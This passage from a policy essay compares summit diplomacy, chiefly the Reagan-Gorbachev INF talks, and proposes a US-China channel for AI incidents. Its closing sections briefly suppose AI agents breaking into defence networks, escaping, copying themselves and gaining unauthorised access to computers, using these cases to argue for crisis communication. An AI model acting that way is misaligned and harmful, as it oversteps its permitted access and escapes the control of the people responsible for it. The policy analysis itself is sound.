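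The Strategic and Economic Dialogue had the opposite weakness. Almost every department wanted a part in it, so its annual meeting became enormous. By the mid-2010s the strategic half alone produced lists of more than 100 outcomes, many of which were plans for officials to keep talking. In 2014 Congress's auditors urged American agencies to report better on whether China had kept its trade commitments. The investment treaty talks relaunched at the 2013 dialogue never produced a treaty. After Trump took office, he and Xi replaced the dialogue with four smaller ones, most of which did not last.

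The two working groups attached to the dialogue in 2013 fared very differently. China suspended the cyber security group in May 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, although the main dialogue met in Beijing as planned that July. The climate group began with five practical projects, including cleaner lorries and better data on emissions. In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced national targets for limiting greenhouse gases, which helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later. A few senior envoys did most of the final bargaining over the targets, so the group does not deserve all the credit. But it kept the two governments' climate officials, along with the energy and environment ministries, working together on a short list of subjects in the sixteen months before the leaders had a decision to make.

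## Using a series of summits to negotiate an agreement

Reagan and Gorbachev also left most of the work to officials between their meetings, but they bargained over missile numbers in person. When they first met, in Geneva in November 1985, their governments had agreed on almost nothing. In December 1987 they signed a treaty in Washington that eliminated a class of nuclear missile. Both countries have since released many of the records, so researchers can see which points the leaders settled and which they left to others.

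The treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which negotiators called intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). In Europe these were mainly the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO began to deploy in late 1983. The two countries had two other disputes at the same time. One was over the long-range weapons they aimed at each other's territory, which were the subject of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). The other was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, Reagan's programme for a shield in space against those weapons. The Soviets feared that the shield would let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation, and they wanted to use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to restrict SDI to laboratory research.

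| Summit | Open beforehand | Settled by the leaders | Left unsettled | Officials' work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, November 1985 | Almost everything | Two more summits; a statement that nobody can win a nuclear war | All the main arms questions | Internal reviews, letters and arms talks |
| Reykjavik, October 1986 | Missile numbers, missiles in Asia, tests of SDI | Terms for INF; human rights as a regular subject | SDI, and with it the whole package | Ministers' meetings, allied approval, treaty text |
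| Washington, December 1987 | Little on INF, much on START | Signature of the INF Treaty | START and SDI | Answers to the Senate; more START talks |
| Moscow, May–June 1988 | START and SDI | Exchange of the papers that put the INF Treaty into force | START and SDI | START talks, which ended in a treaty in 1991 |

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

Knowing the date of the Geneva summit months ahead did not make the American government decide whether SDI was open to negotiation. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, said it was not. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wanted to keep it as a possible bargaining chip. According to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, Reagan was reluctant to choose between them, and the quarrel kept the Americans from producing a draft communiqué before the meeting. In Moscow this looked like a sign that Washington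 wasn't serious.

Reagan and Gorbachev argued about SDI in Geneva without result. They also got on better than either had expected, and agreed to meet again in Washington and then in Moscow. Shultz had told Reagan beforehand that agreeing to further meetings might be the most important outcome, because it could establish a process for making decisions. But they did not set dates, and the process soon slowed.

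In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, beginning with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) show that Reagan's advisers spent more than a month on the reply. They could dismiss the plan as propaganda, respond only to its first stage, or offer their own plan that also addressed Soviet concerns about SDI. Reagan was keener than most of them and asked why the world should wait until 2000, but he chose the second option, and his February letter dealt only with the missiles in Europe. No date had been set for the next summit, so his administration was under no obligation to answer sooner or more boldly.

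Gorbachev did not visit Washington that year. Rozanne Ridgway, Shultz's senior official for Europe, said in an oral history interview with ADST that the American bombing of Libya did most to raise tension. More spy cases followed, and then the Soviets arrested an American reporter. The leaders had promised each other a series of summits, but a quarrel could still postpone the next one indefinitely.

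In September 1986 Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting with Reagan in Iceland or London. He complained that the arms talks would make no progress unless the two leaders intervened, and he wanted the meeting to produce instructions for both countries' negotiators. Most earlier summits had come at the end of the officials' work, but Gorbachev wanted this one to restart it.

### Two days in Reykjavik

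The Americans had little more than a week between the summit's announcement and their flight to Iceland. Shultz insists in *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, a chapter of his memoirs, that they were still prepared. Officials had argued over most of the subjects for years, so the Americans brought a large black book of approved positions.

Gorbachev arrived with a package of proposals. Both countries would halve their strategic weapons, remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten more years, and confine research on space weapons to laboratories. He no longer asked the Americans to count British and French missiles in their total, which removed an old obstacle. Reagan objected that the offer left out Soviet missiles in Asia. His adviser Richard Perle pointed out that the Soviets could move missiles to Asia and later bring them back.

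At the end of the first day the leaders told two groups of officials to work overnight, one on arms control and the other on everything else. In the arms control group, Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, negotiated with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the most senior Soviet soldier. At two in the morning Nitze woke Shultz to complain that a colleague opposed any flexibility. Shultz replied that Nitze was in charge and that nobody else in the group had a veto. By breakfast Nitze and Akhromeyev had agreed to limit each side to 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. They had also agreed to count a bomber as one warhead, however many gravity bombs or short-range missiles it carried.

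Without the bomber rule, the two governments could not define an equal limit, because the United States had more bombers and the Soviet Union more ballistic missiles. The negotiators had a firm deadline, since both leaders would ask for results in the morning. Akhromeyev also had the rank to make decisions, and Shultz had just allowed Nitze to proceed despite his colleagues' objections.

Shultz calls the night's work a breakthrough, but he had helped to run the summit and had reasons to defend it. The minutes that Hunt and Reynolds quote are gloomier. In them, Akhromeyev says that the two sides had moved closer on strategic weapons, but that their disagreement over missile defence made reductions impossible.

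On the second morning the leaders settled the main INF question themselves. Neither country would keep INF missiles in Europe, and each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviets in Asia and the Americans at home. Before accepting, Reagan glanced at Shultz, who whispered that the terms were better than any they had been willing to accept before they came. The deal would have cut the Soviet total from more than 1,400 warheads to 100.

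But Gorbachev would not separate INF from the rest of his package. When his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked whether they could at least agree on how long to keep the ABM Treaty, Gorbachev cut him off. In an extra session that Sunday afternoon, both leaders came to think that only the word "laboratories" divided them. Shultz told Reagan afterwards that this was a mistake. The word stood for a real dispute over how far the United States could develop a missile defence, and the leaders also disagreed about whether to abolish all strategic weapons or only ballistic missiles. Hunt and Reynolds find the minutes unclear about which weapons the two tired men were offering to give up. The leaders had been able to agree on a number for Asia, but they were much worse at drafting a treaty clause.

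### The ministers' meetings and the separation of INF from missile defence

Less than three weeks after Reykjavik, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, softened its position and agreed to accept SDI tests outside the laboratory as long as they did not take place in space. Soviet officials were not to reveal this until the Americans explained what they meant by a laboratory. A Soviet official hinted to Shultz that Moscow could be flexible, and Shultz wanted the negotiators to discuss exactly which tests the ABM Treaty allowed. Weinberger took his objections to Reagan, who sided with him. Shultz met Shevardnadze in Vienna that November with instructions that left him nothing to explore, so Shevardnadze never told him about the new Soviet position.

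They had no summit to prepare for either. Shultz had advised Reagan after Reykjavik to stop referring to a future one.

The Soviets broke the deadlock in February 1987. Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that the package restricted only the Soviets, because the Americans could call it Moscow's final offer and change nothing. He also saw an opportunity in Reagan's troubles. Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate in November, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that funded rebels in Nicaragua, had damaged his reputation. The Politburo agreed the next day to separate INF from the package and negotiate on it alone. The last summit had ended four months earlier, and nobody had set a date for another.

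Shultz flew to Moscow in April. Weinberger had persuaded Reagan to sign instructions so narrow that Shultz thought they were almost designed to prevent progress. Gorbachev nevertheless accepted the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Asia as well as Europe and proposed inspections that went further than Washington wanted. He also offered to scrap shorter-range missiles in Europe, of which the Soviets had about 160 and the Americans none. Under his instructions, Shultz had to respond by arguing for the right to build American missiles of this kind.

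The allies also needed time. NATO did not approve the terms until June, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, waited until late August to agree to give up a group of ageing missiles that carried American warheads. The Politburo had meanwhile approved eliminating both classes of missile in Europe and Asia. After Shevardnadze visited Washington in September, Shultz announced that the two countries had agreed in principle on a treaty.

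These meetings achieved more than most ministerial talks partly because each minister also saw the other country's leader. Shultz negotiated with Gorbachev in April and again in October. The Office of the Historian's *207. Editorial Note* records that Shevardnadze went from the State Department to the White House on 15 September to meet Reagan. The groups were also small. Simons, Timbie and Puschel told Shultz in *220. Memorandum to Secretary of State Shultz* that Shevardnadze wanted "big teams" for his next visit, by which they meant only seven Soviets in the meeting with Shultz and eight in the meeting with the president.

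The agenda for these meetings covered arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations. Shultz had proposed it to Reagan in January 1983. The historian Kieninger presents it as a break with linkage, which Henry Kissinger had practised in the 1970s. Shultz did not want a dispute in one area to stop work in the others, and he began with small matters such as consulates and a cultural agreement. In an April 1987 memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Preface*, Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, called the agenda steady but flexible, and able to deal with both good and bad Soviet behaviour.

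The ministers could do useful work on other parts of the agenda while talks on SDI were deadlocked. In Reykjavik the Soviets accepted human rights as a regular subject, and Ridgway tried to set up a way to raise individual cases without waiting for a summit. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told Shultz in confidence that Soviet forces would leave Afghanistan. On arms control, though, the Soviets were now the ones practising linkage, making agreement on one issue depend on another, and the INF talks moved forward once they stopped.

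### When a date forced a decision

In October 1987 Gorbachev tried to use the date of the Washington summit as a bargaining chip. Both foreign ministers thought experts could finish the treaty within two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Hitch May Not Hurt Strategic Pact Drive, U.S. Aide Says*, and the White House expected Shultz to return from Moscow with a choice of dates. But in a four-and-a-half-hour meeting, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Balks on Summit Date* (1987), Gorbachev refused to set a date while the dispute over SDI remained open.

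Gorbachev gained nothing by withholding a date for the summit. The Americans did not change their position, and within a week the Soviets reversed theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Discounts Summit-Pact Link* reported that the American ambassador had no authority to offer anything new when he met Shevardnadze to arrange the visit. Officials in Washington could only guess why the Soviets had changed course. Perhaps Gorbachev's opponents in the Kremlin had held him back the week before, or perhaps he thought the stock market crash had weakened Reagan. Hunt and Reynolds think he wanted the INF Treaty too much to risk it.

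The date worked well as a deadline once the governments had fixed it. Ridgway told ADST that the ceremony had to take place at one o'clock on 8 December because Nancy Reagan and her astrologer had chosen the day. The Soviets disliked the date but could not change it. Ridgway haggled over the remaining details with a Soviet deputy foreign minister by telephone from her house. In the last phase of the talks, the Soviets handed over full data on their missiles, and the colonel who delivered them remarked that he would have been shot for doing so a week earlier. Thomas Graham, an official at the American arms control agency, recalled that the negotiators initialled the treaty on a US Air Force plane from Geneva the day before the leaders signed it.

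By then only narrow questions remained, and Pinfari's study of peace talks suggests that deadlines work best on such questions. The summit date did not help settle the larger dispute over START and SDI. The Office of the Historian's *243. Editorial Note* shows that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on the first full day of the visit, after less than two hours of talks that morning. They had two more days to discuss START and SDI, but still left without a shared account of what they had decided. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results* (1987) reported that Reagan thought his understanding with Gorbachev had resolved the SDI question, while Shultz said he saw no sign that Moscow had stopped linking cuts in long-range weapons to limits on SDI.

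The approach of the Moscow summit had almost the reverse effect on START. Gorbachev hoped to sign a START treaty there. Reagan's national security staff worried about being rushed and listed ways to slow the conversation down, so that the deadline would put pressure on the Soviets instead. Then the US Navy refused to give up its sea-launched cruise missiles. Negotiators had been trying to resolve this problem since Reykjavik, where they spent an hour and a half on a single sentence about the missiles. The summit ended without a START agreement.

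The upcoming Moscow summit may have helped the INF Treaty get through the Senate, its last obstacle. Senators had doubts about the inspection arrangements, and technical experts had to return to Geneva to work out more details. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, two days before the summit opened. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that senators did not want Reagan to arrive in Moscow without it. He and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification papers there, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June. Three years later, according to Kieninger, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, most of them Soviet.

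### Why the summits of the 1970s lost momentum

Nixon and Brezhnev met in 1972, 1973 and 1974, but only the first summit produced a major limit on nuclear weapons. In Moscow in May 1972, they signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I, an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Negotiators had spent two and a half years preparing both agreements and settled the last points during the visit. The next two summits produced lesser agreements. One limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the Senate had still not approved it when Reagan went to Reykjavik in 1986.

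In Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, set a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side. No more than 1,320 of these could be missiles with multiple warheads. Officials took more than four and a half years to turn these limits into a treaty, SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in 1979 but the United States never ratified.

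The first agreement was probably the easiest, because a freeze let each country keep what it had. An equal ceiling required the two countries to decide which weapons counted. Ford and Brezhnev left Vladivostok without settling whether their ceiling covered new American cruise missiles or a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire, and officials argued about both for years. At Reykjavik, by contrast, Nitze and Akhromeyev worked out how to count bombers while the leaders were still there.

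American domestic politics also slowed the negotiations. Nixon's last summit with Brezhnev ended about five weeks before he resigned over Watergate. In 1976 Ford had to defend his arms control policy against a challenger in his own party, Ronald Reagan. In 1977 Carter began by proposing much deeper cuts than the Vladivostok terms required, and the Soviets rejected his proposal. Between the Vladivostok and Vienna summits, American and Soviet leaders met only in 1975, when Ford and Brezhnev attended a European conference in Helsinki. The yearly summits therefore ended just as the hard drafting began, and nobody can know whether continuing them would have sped it up.

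A series of US-Soviet summits might not have produced an agreement, given how both governments ran their summits. Shultz describes the usual one as a performance for which officials had agreed on almost every detail in advance. Such a meeting is a good way to finish what officials have prepared, but when they are stuck on the main subject, as they were in 1973 and 1974, the leaders have only secondary agreements to sign. Kieninger thinks linkage made matters worse, because a crisis anywhere could hold up an agreement that both governments wanted.

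Meeting frequency does not explain why the later series did better. Nixon and Brezhnev's summits were about a year apart, and Reagan and Gorbachev waited eleven months to meet again after Geneva and then fourteen months after Reykjavik.

### What the meetings contributed

Historians give several reasons for the success of 1987, and each leaves the summits a different share of the credit.

Kieninger gives much of the credit to **NATO's decision to deploy its own missiles**. In November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped their missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. The Soviets refused because they would have given up existing missiles while NATO gave up only planned ones. Once the Pershing IIs were in West Germany, the Soviets had something to gain from a trade, and Gorbachev called these missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". But the Soviets first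 responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and they made their large concessions almost three years later, under a new leader. The deployment therefore explains why the Soviets had a reason to bargain, but it explains the timing less well. If it was the main cause, the summits served only to work out terms, such as the 100 warheads in Asia.

Gorbachev's domestic needs explain the timing better. Hunt and Reynolds put Soviet military spending at 20 or 30 per cent of the economy, and quote him warning his advisers just before Reykjavik that the country would lose a new arms race. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft in Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers and promote more loyal ones. He made two of his most important moves, untying the package and dropping his conditions for the Washington visit, away from any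 summit. On this view, the series gave him an occasion for concessions he had to make anyway. That was still useful, because when he tried to restart the talks by letter in January 1986, he got a slow and partial answer.

**Reagan's aims and political position** explain why the Americans accepted. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, unlike most of his conservative supporters, and that the zero option was a sincere offer, though many experts had seen it as a way to avoid negotiating. When Gorbachev accepted it, Reagan was happy to go ahead, and after Iran-Contra he badly needed a success. Granieri thinks neither his beliefs nor his difficulties would have been enough alone. He also argues that Weinberger was not merely a spoiler, since he had proposed the zero option in 1981 and supported the treaty in 1987. If Reagan's beliefs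 were decisive, the summits mattered because they let him deal directly with a leader who shared them, when many of his own advisers hoped he would drop the idea.

The evidence that the meetings themselves helped comes mainly from Reykjavik. Shultz argues that the leaders' presence settled disputes that had been stuck in the bureaucracy for years. He can cite a rule for counting bombers, agreed in one night, and a limit on missiles in Asia, agreed the next morning. However, Gorbachev had decided before he left Moscow to stop counting British and French missiles, and the agreement to include shorter-range missiles came later, through ministers, allies and the Politburo.

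START is a useful check on all four explanations. The same two leaders discussed it at the same summits, under much the same pressures, and did not finish it. The meetings were clearly not enough by themselves, and neither were Gorbachev's economic problems or Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. INF was an easier subject because the missiles made up only about 5 per cent of the two nuclear stockpiles, the Americans had already made a proposal that the Soviets could accept, and the two sides could separate it from SDI. The summits probably brought the INF Treaty forward and made its terms more sweeping, but they do not seem to be why either government wanted it.

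### A sequence for other negotiations

The INF talks suggest a sequence in which leaders set the aim, ministers narrow the options, experts draft the text, and leaders settle whatever remains. The actual negotiation was less orderly, and planners can learn as much from its faults as from its successes.

| Stage | What it should produce | In the INF talks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the aim | One stated outcome, and a decision on whether it depends on anything else | No missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere | Gorbachev made it depend on SDI for another four months |
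| Ministers narrow the options | A short list of open points with the choices for each | Worldwide elimination, including shorter-range missiles | Shultz's instructions kept him from accepting a good offer |
| Experts draft | A full text with definitions and data | The final text, finished in the last days before the signing | Senators found the inspection terms unclear |
| Leaders settle the remainder | Decisions on one or two points, then signature | Ministers and experts had left almost nothing to settle | On SDI, the Americans could not agree on what the leaders had decided |

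Experts have to do some work before the leaders set the aim, a lesson Shultz drew from Reykjavik. Negotiators in Geneva had already discussed START and INF at length, so the leaders could move quickly on both. Opponents in Washington had prevented serious talks about SDI, and the summit broke down over it. Before leaders choose an aim, each side should at least know how the other defines the main terms. After Vladivostok, officials spent a long time on a definition that the leaders had skipped.

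A minister who may only repeat the current position can't discover that the other government has changed its position, as Shultz and Shevardnadze found in Vienna. A leader could let the minister discuss one step beyond the official position, on the understanding that nothing said there binds either side until both leaders approve it. Officials who oppose the talks will dislike this and should state their objections before the minister leaves. The leader should then choose between their advice and the minister's, which Reagan often avoided doing.

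Leaders should set the date of the next summit separately from the date of a signing. After Geneva and Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev could have set a date for their next meeting without promising to sign anything there. Setting a signing date made sense only in October 1987, when both ministers believed that experts could finish their work within weeks.

The timetable also needs to allow time for governments and legislatures outside the talks. The NATO allies took from April to late August 1987 to accept terms that Gorbachev had largely offered Shultz in two days, and the Senate took more than five months to approve the treaty. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, learned what Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik only afterwards. She was horrified, and within about a month she flew to see him and secured a joint statement supporting nuclear deterrence.

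## Preventing misjudgement and handling AI incidents between meetings

Repeated meetings may correct a leader's mistaken view of what a rival wants in the long run. Reagan and Gorbachev, for example, had four summits over two and a half years in which to form a view of each other. Meetings can do little about a mistaken view of a sudden event. A president who learns at night that an AI system has broken into a defence network may have only an hour to form a view, and needs a channel that somebody answers day or night.

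### How well leaders read each other

The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people who meet in person can pick up each other's intentions from expression, tone and posture, because the brain partly simulates what it sees another person do. Letters and intelligence reports lack these cues. Holmes thinks meeting in person helps explain how Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other. He relies partly on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells contribute to understanding intentions.

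Laboratory studies of lying are less encouraging. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that participants correctly told truth from lies 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Participants believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the false ones. Many of the speakers were strangers with little at stake, so a leader who spends hours with a rival after a full briefing may do better, although the rival is probably also better at lying than a student volunteer.

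After his first meeting with Adolf Hitler, in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, yet thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Chamberlain seems to have read Hitler's face correctly but ignored what he saw, perhaps because he badly wanted an agreement.

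Keren Yarhi-Milo looked for the same habit in other leaders in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using some 30,000 documents about how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders often gave more weight to vivid personal impressions than to costly actions such as arms programmes, and they noticed the impressions that fitted what they already believed. Their intelligence agencies mostly studied weapons. Members of one government could therefore judge the same leader differently. Reagan and Shultz, who met Gorbachev repeatedly, came to think he wanted real change, while Weinberger, who did not attend the Geneva and Reykjavik summits, hardly changed his opinion.

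Leaders found their personal impressions as convincing when they badly misjudged Hitler as when they judged Gorbachev well. To guard against such misjudgements, a government can have its analysts write down before a summit what they expect the rival to do over the next six months, and have the leader do the same after it. If the two forecasts differ, the rival's conduct will show which was closer.

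Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that personal trust lets leaders recognise a conciliatory gesture they would otherwise dismiss as a trick. One of his cases shows that such trust may help very little. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and the two got on well. Pakistani soldiers were meanwhile moving into Indian-held positions in Kashmir, and by May the countries were fighting. People still argue about how much Sharif knew, so Vajpayee may have judged him correctly but misjudged what Pakistan was doing. Leaders could easily make a similar mistake with AI, because a president may be sincere but not know what a company's agents are doing.

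### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna about six weeks after the Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles whom the United States had trained. When Kennedy raised the danger of miscalculation on the first day, Khrushchev lost his temper. He called the word vague and complained that the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to sit like a schoolboy with its hands on the desk. Kennedy also let himself be drawn into an argument about communism, which his advisers had told him to avoid. On the second day Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany in December that would end Western rights in Berlin.

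Kennedy told the journalist James Reston that Khrushchev had treated him roughly because Khrushchev thought anyone inexperienced enough to get into the Bay of Pigs would be easy to push around. In July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence. East Germany closed the border in Berlin in August, and in May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba.

Reynolds plausibly links Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba to the impression of Kennedy he formed in Vienna. But if Kennedy was right, much of that impression came from the Bay of Pigs, before the two men met. Khrushchev also had other reasons to send the missiles. He wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion, and American officials had announced in October 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range nuclear weapons. The summit is better evidence that a meeting can fail to prevent a misjudgement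 than that the Vienna meeting caused one.

Kennedy and Khrushchev never met again. They wrote to each other privately from that September, but a second meeting would have given Kennedy a chance to show that Khrushchev had underrated him. It would also have given Khrushchev a less risky way to test his opinion of Kennedy than shipping missiles to Cuba.

### Comparing words with conduct

A second meeting is useful mainly because time has passed since the first. A leader's impression from one meeting is weak evidence of a rival's sincerity. If she initially thinks he is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and judges sincerity as well as the people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments judged statements, a good impression raises the probability that he is sincere from 50 per cent to 61 ÷ (61 + 53), or about 54 per cent.

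Suppose the rival makes one specific promise at each meeting. A sincere rival keeps such promises 90 per cent of the time, while an insincere one keeps them 60 per cent of the time because some require little sacrifice. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each promise as independent of the others.

| What the leader learns | Probability that the rival is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
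| One good impression | 54% |
| One kept promise | 60% |
| Four kept promises in a row | 84% |
| One broken promise | 20% |

If an insincere rival would keep the promises just as often, because they are all easy, the leader learns nothing from them.

During the Reagan-Gorbachev series, Shevardnadze told Shultz in confidence that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the Americans could then watch for the withdrawal. It began in May 1988, two weeks before the Moscow summit, and ended the following February. Xi's 2015 promise to Obama was harder to check. Each government promised not to support the hacking of trade secrets intended to give its companies an advantage, and Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. On AI, a promise to name a duty officer by March is more informative than a promise to act responsibly, because the other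 side can check whether it was kept.

Frequent meetings don't by themselves prevent misjudgement. George W. Bush said in June 2001 that he had looked Putin in the eye and got a sense of his soul. They met more than twenty times over the next seven years, and both were at the Beijing Olympics in August 2008 when Russia went to war with Georgia. A leader who has publicly vouched for a rival may be slow to notice evidence against him. The sherpa should keep a dated list of what the other leader said and then did, and show it to the president before each summit.

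### The hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union built their hotline because messages between them had been slow during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive and translate a long letter in which Khrushchev suggested terms. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it began working on 30 August 1963. The line carried typed text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language. Text gave translators time and left both governments with the same record. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so each side knew that the machines worked and that the other end was staffed.

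Leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent planes towards it. The Soviets might have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, why the planes were in the air, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

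A notice about an AI incident could be just as short, but it would be harder to write. Johnson knew what his planes were doing because he commanded them. A president whose country's AI agent has escaped may learn of it days later from a company that doesn't fully understand what happened.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed offices that exchange routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. The centers kept the leaders' hotline free for emergencies and gave officials daily practice in exchanging messages.

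### EP-3 and the US-China record

The United States and China have also had several lines, but with a poorer record. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed there without permission. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered, as they had after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

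China held the 24 crew members for eleven days while diplomats argued over an apology. They settled on a letter in which the American ambassador said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. The wording let Beijing present the letter as an apology while Washington could still deny that it was one.

The two armed forces already had an agreement about such encounters, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which their defence ministers had signed in January 1998. Under it, officers meet to discuss how ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. It did not include an emergency line, so it was no help on the day of the collision, but the two sides used it to discuss the collision that September.

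The MMCA talks were among those that China suspended in 2022, but they later resumed. American and Chinese officers met in April and November 2025, according to *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*, a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In Hawaii that November they reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, though the Chinese navy also criticised American patrols in its public statement. Reviewing past cases gives officers practice in describing a collision before they have to explain one quickly.

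### Why a line goes unused

The unanswered calls are attributed to officials' reluctance to answer, not to faulty equipment. An official who picks up in the first hours of a crisis often knows less than the caller and may have no permission to speak. If he says something his leaders later contradict, he may lose his job, but nobody will punish him for waiting. Silence can also express anger. Elmgren and Koh note that China left the defence telephone line dormant during the disputes of 2022 and 2023 without ever formally suspending it.

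Some Chinese analysts have a more principled objection. They suspect that a reliable line makes it safer for the United States to continue surveillance flights near China, which they would rather see stopped. Beijing could object to AI notices on the same ground if it thought a quick message had become a licence for American companies to run reckless tests.

The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for responding to an AI agent that copies itself in minutes. A government may not want to call at all, because whoever describes an accident first is often blamed for it.

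Governments can make answering less risky for the person on duty. Both sides could authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm receipt, ask factual questions and promise an update, without commenting on responsibility. They could also require confirmation within an hour and treat a missed one as a fault to discuss at the next working session. Elmgren and Koh want officials to use the channel regularly outside emergencies, and they prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more exposed to political quarrels. These measures would stop junior officers from staying silent out of caution, though a leader could still order them not to reply.

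### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

In September 2026 Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a permanent body for this work. Their employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is an American think tank. The dialogue, AIRID for short, would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
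- exchanging information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Godek and Elmgren propose a structure adapted from the MMCA, in which a coordinating group under appointed representatives would direct several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and non-military matters. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the defence telephone line, would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an encounter between drones.

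Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the dialogue in phases. One sensible order would be to begin with definitions and test messages, which reveal almost nothing, then add real notices, and start joint reviews only after both sides have sent a few notices. The military subgroups could come last so that a dispute over Taiwan would not delay the rest.

The case for AIRID rests on precedent. Godek and Elmgren argue that the United States and China can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, stays narrow and seems useful to both. The MMCA partly supports their argument, since it has lasted more than 25 years, though with interruptions. But AIRID's four functions, spread over military and civilian subgroups, are not especially narrow, and the dialogue could expand as the Strategic and Economic Dialogue did. If ministries start adding topics, the leaders should protect the notification procedure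 first, because it is the only one of the four functions that can't wait for a meeting.

Elmgren and Koh earlier proposed a lighter channel that would be voluntary, carry only technical facts, and exclude attacks that either side attributes to a state. They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk, since neither would then gain by using the channel as leverage.

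### What a notice needs

Governments that share an incident channel need a rule for when to use it. On 20 September 2026, Bessent said that Washington had proposed notices for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on a channel days later. "National security" is a poor severity threshold because each government decides what the term covers.

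Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested more definite triggers. Triolo thought that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

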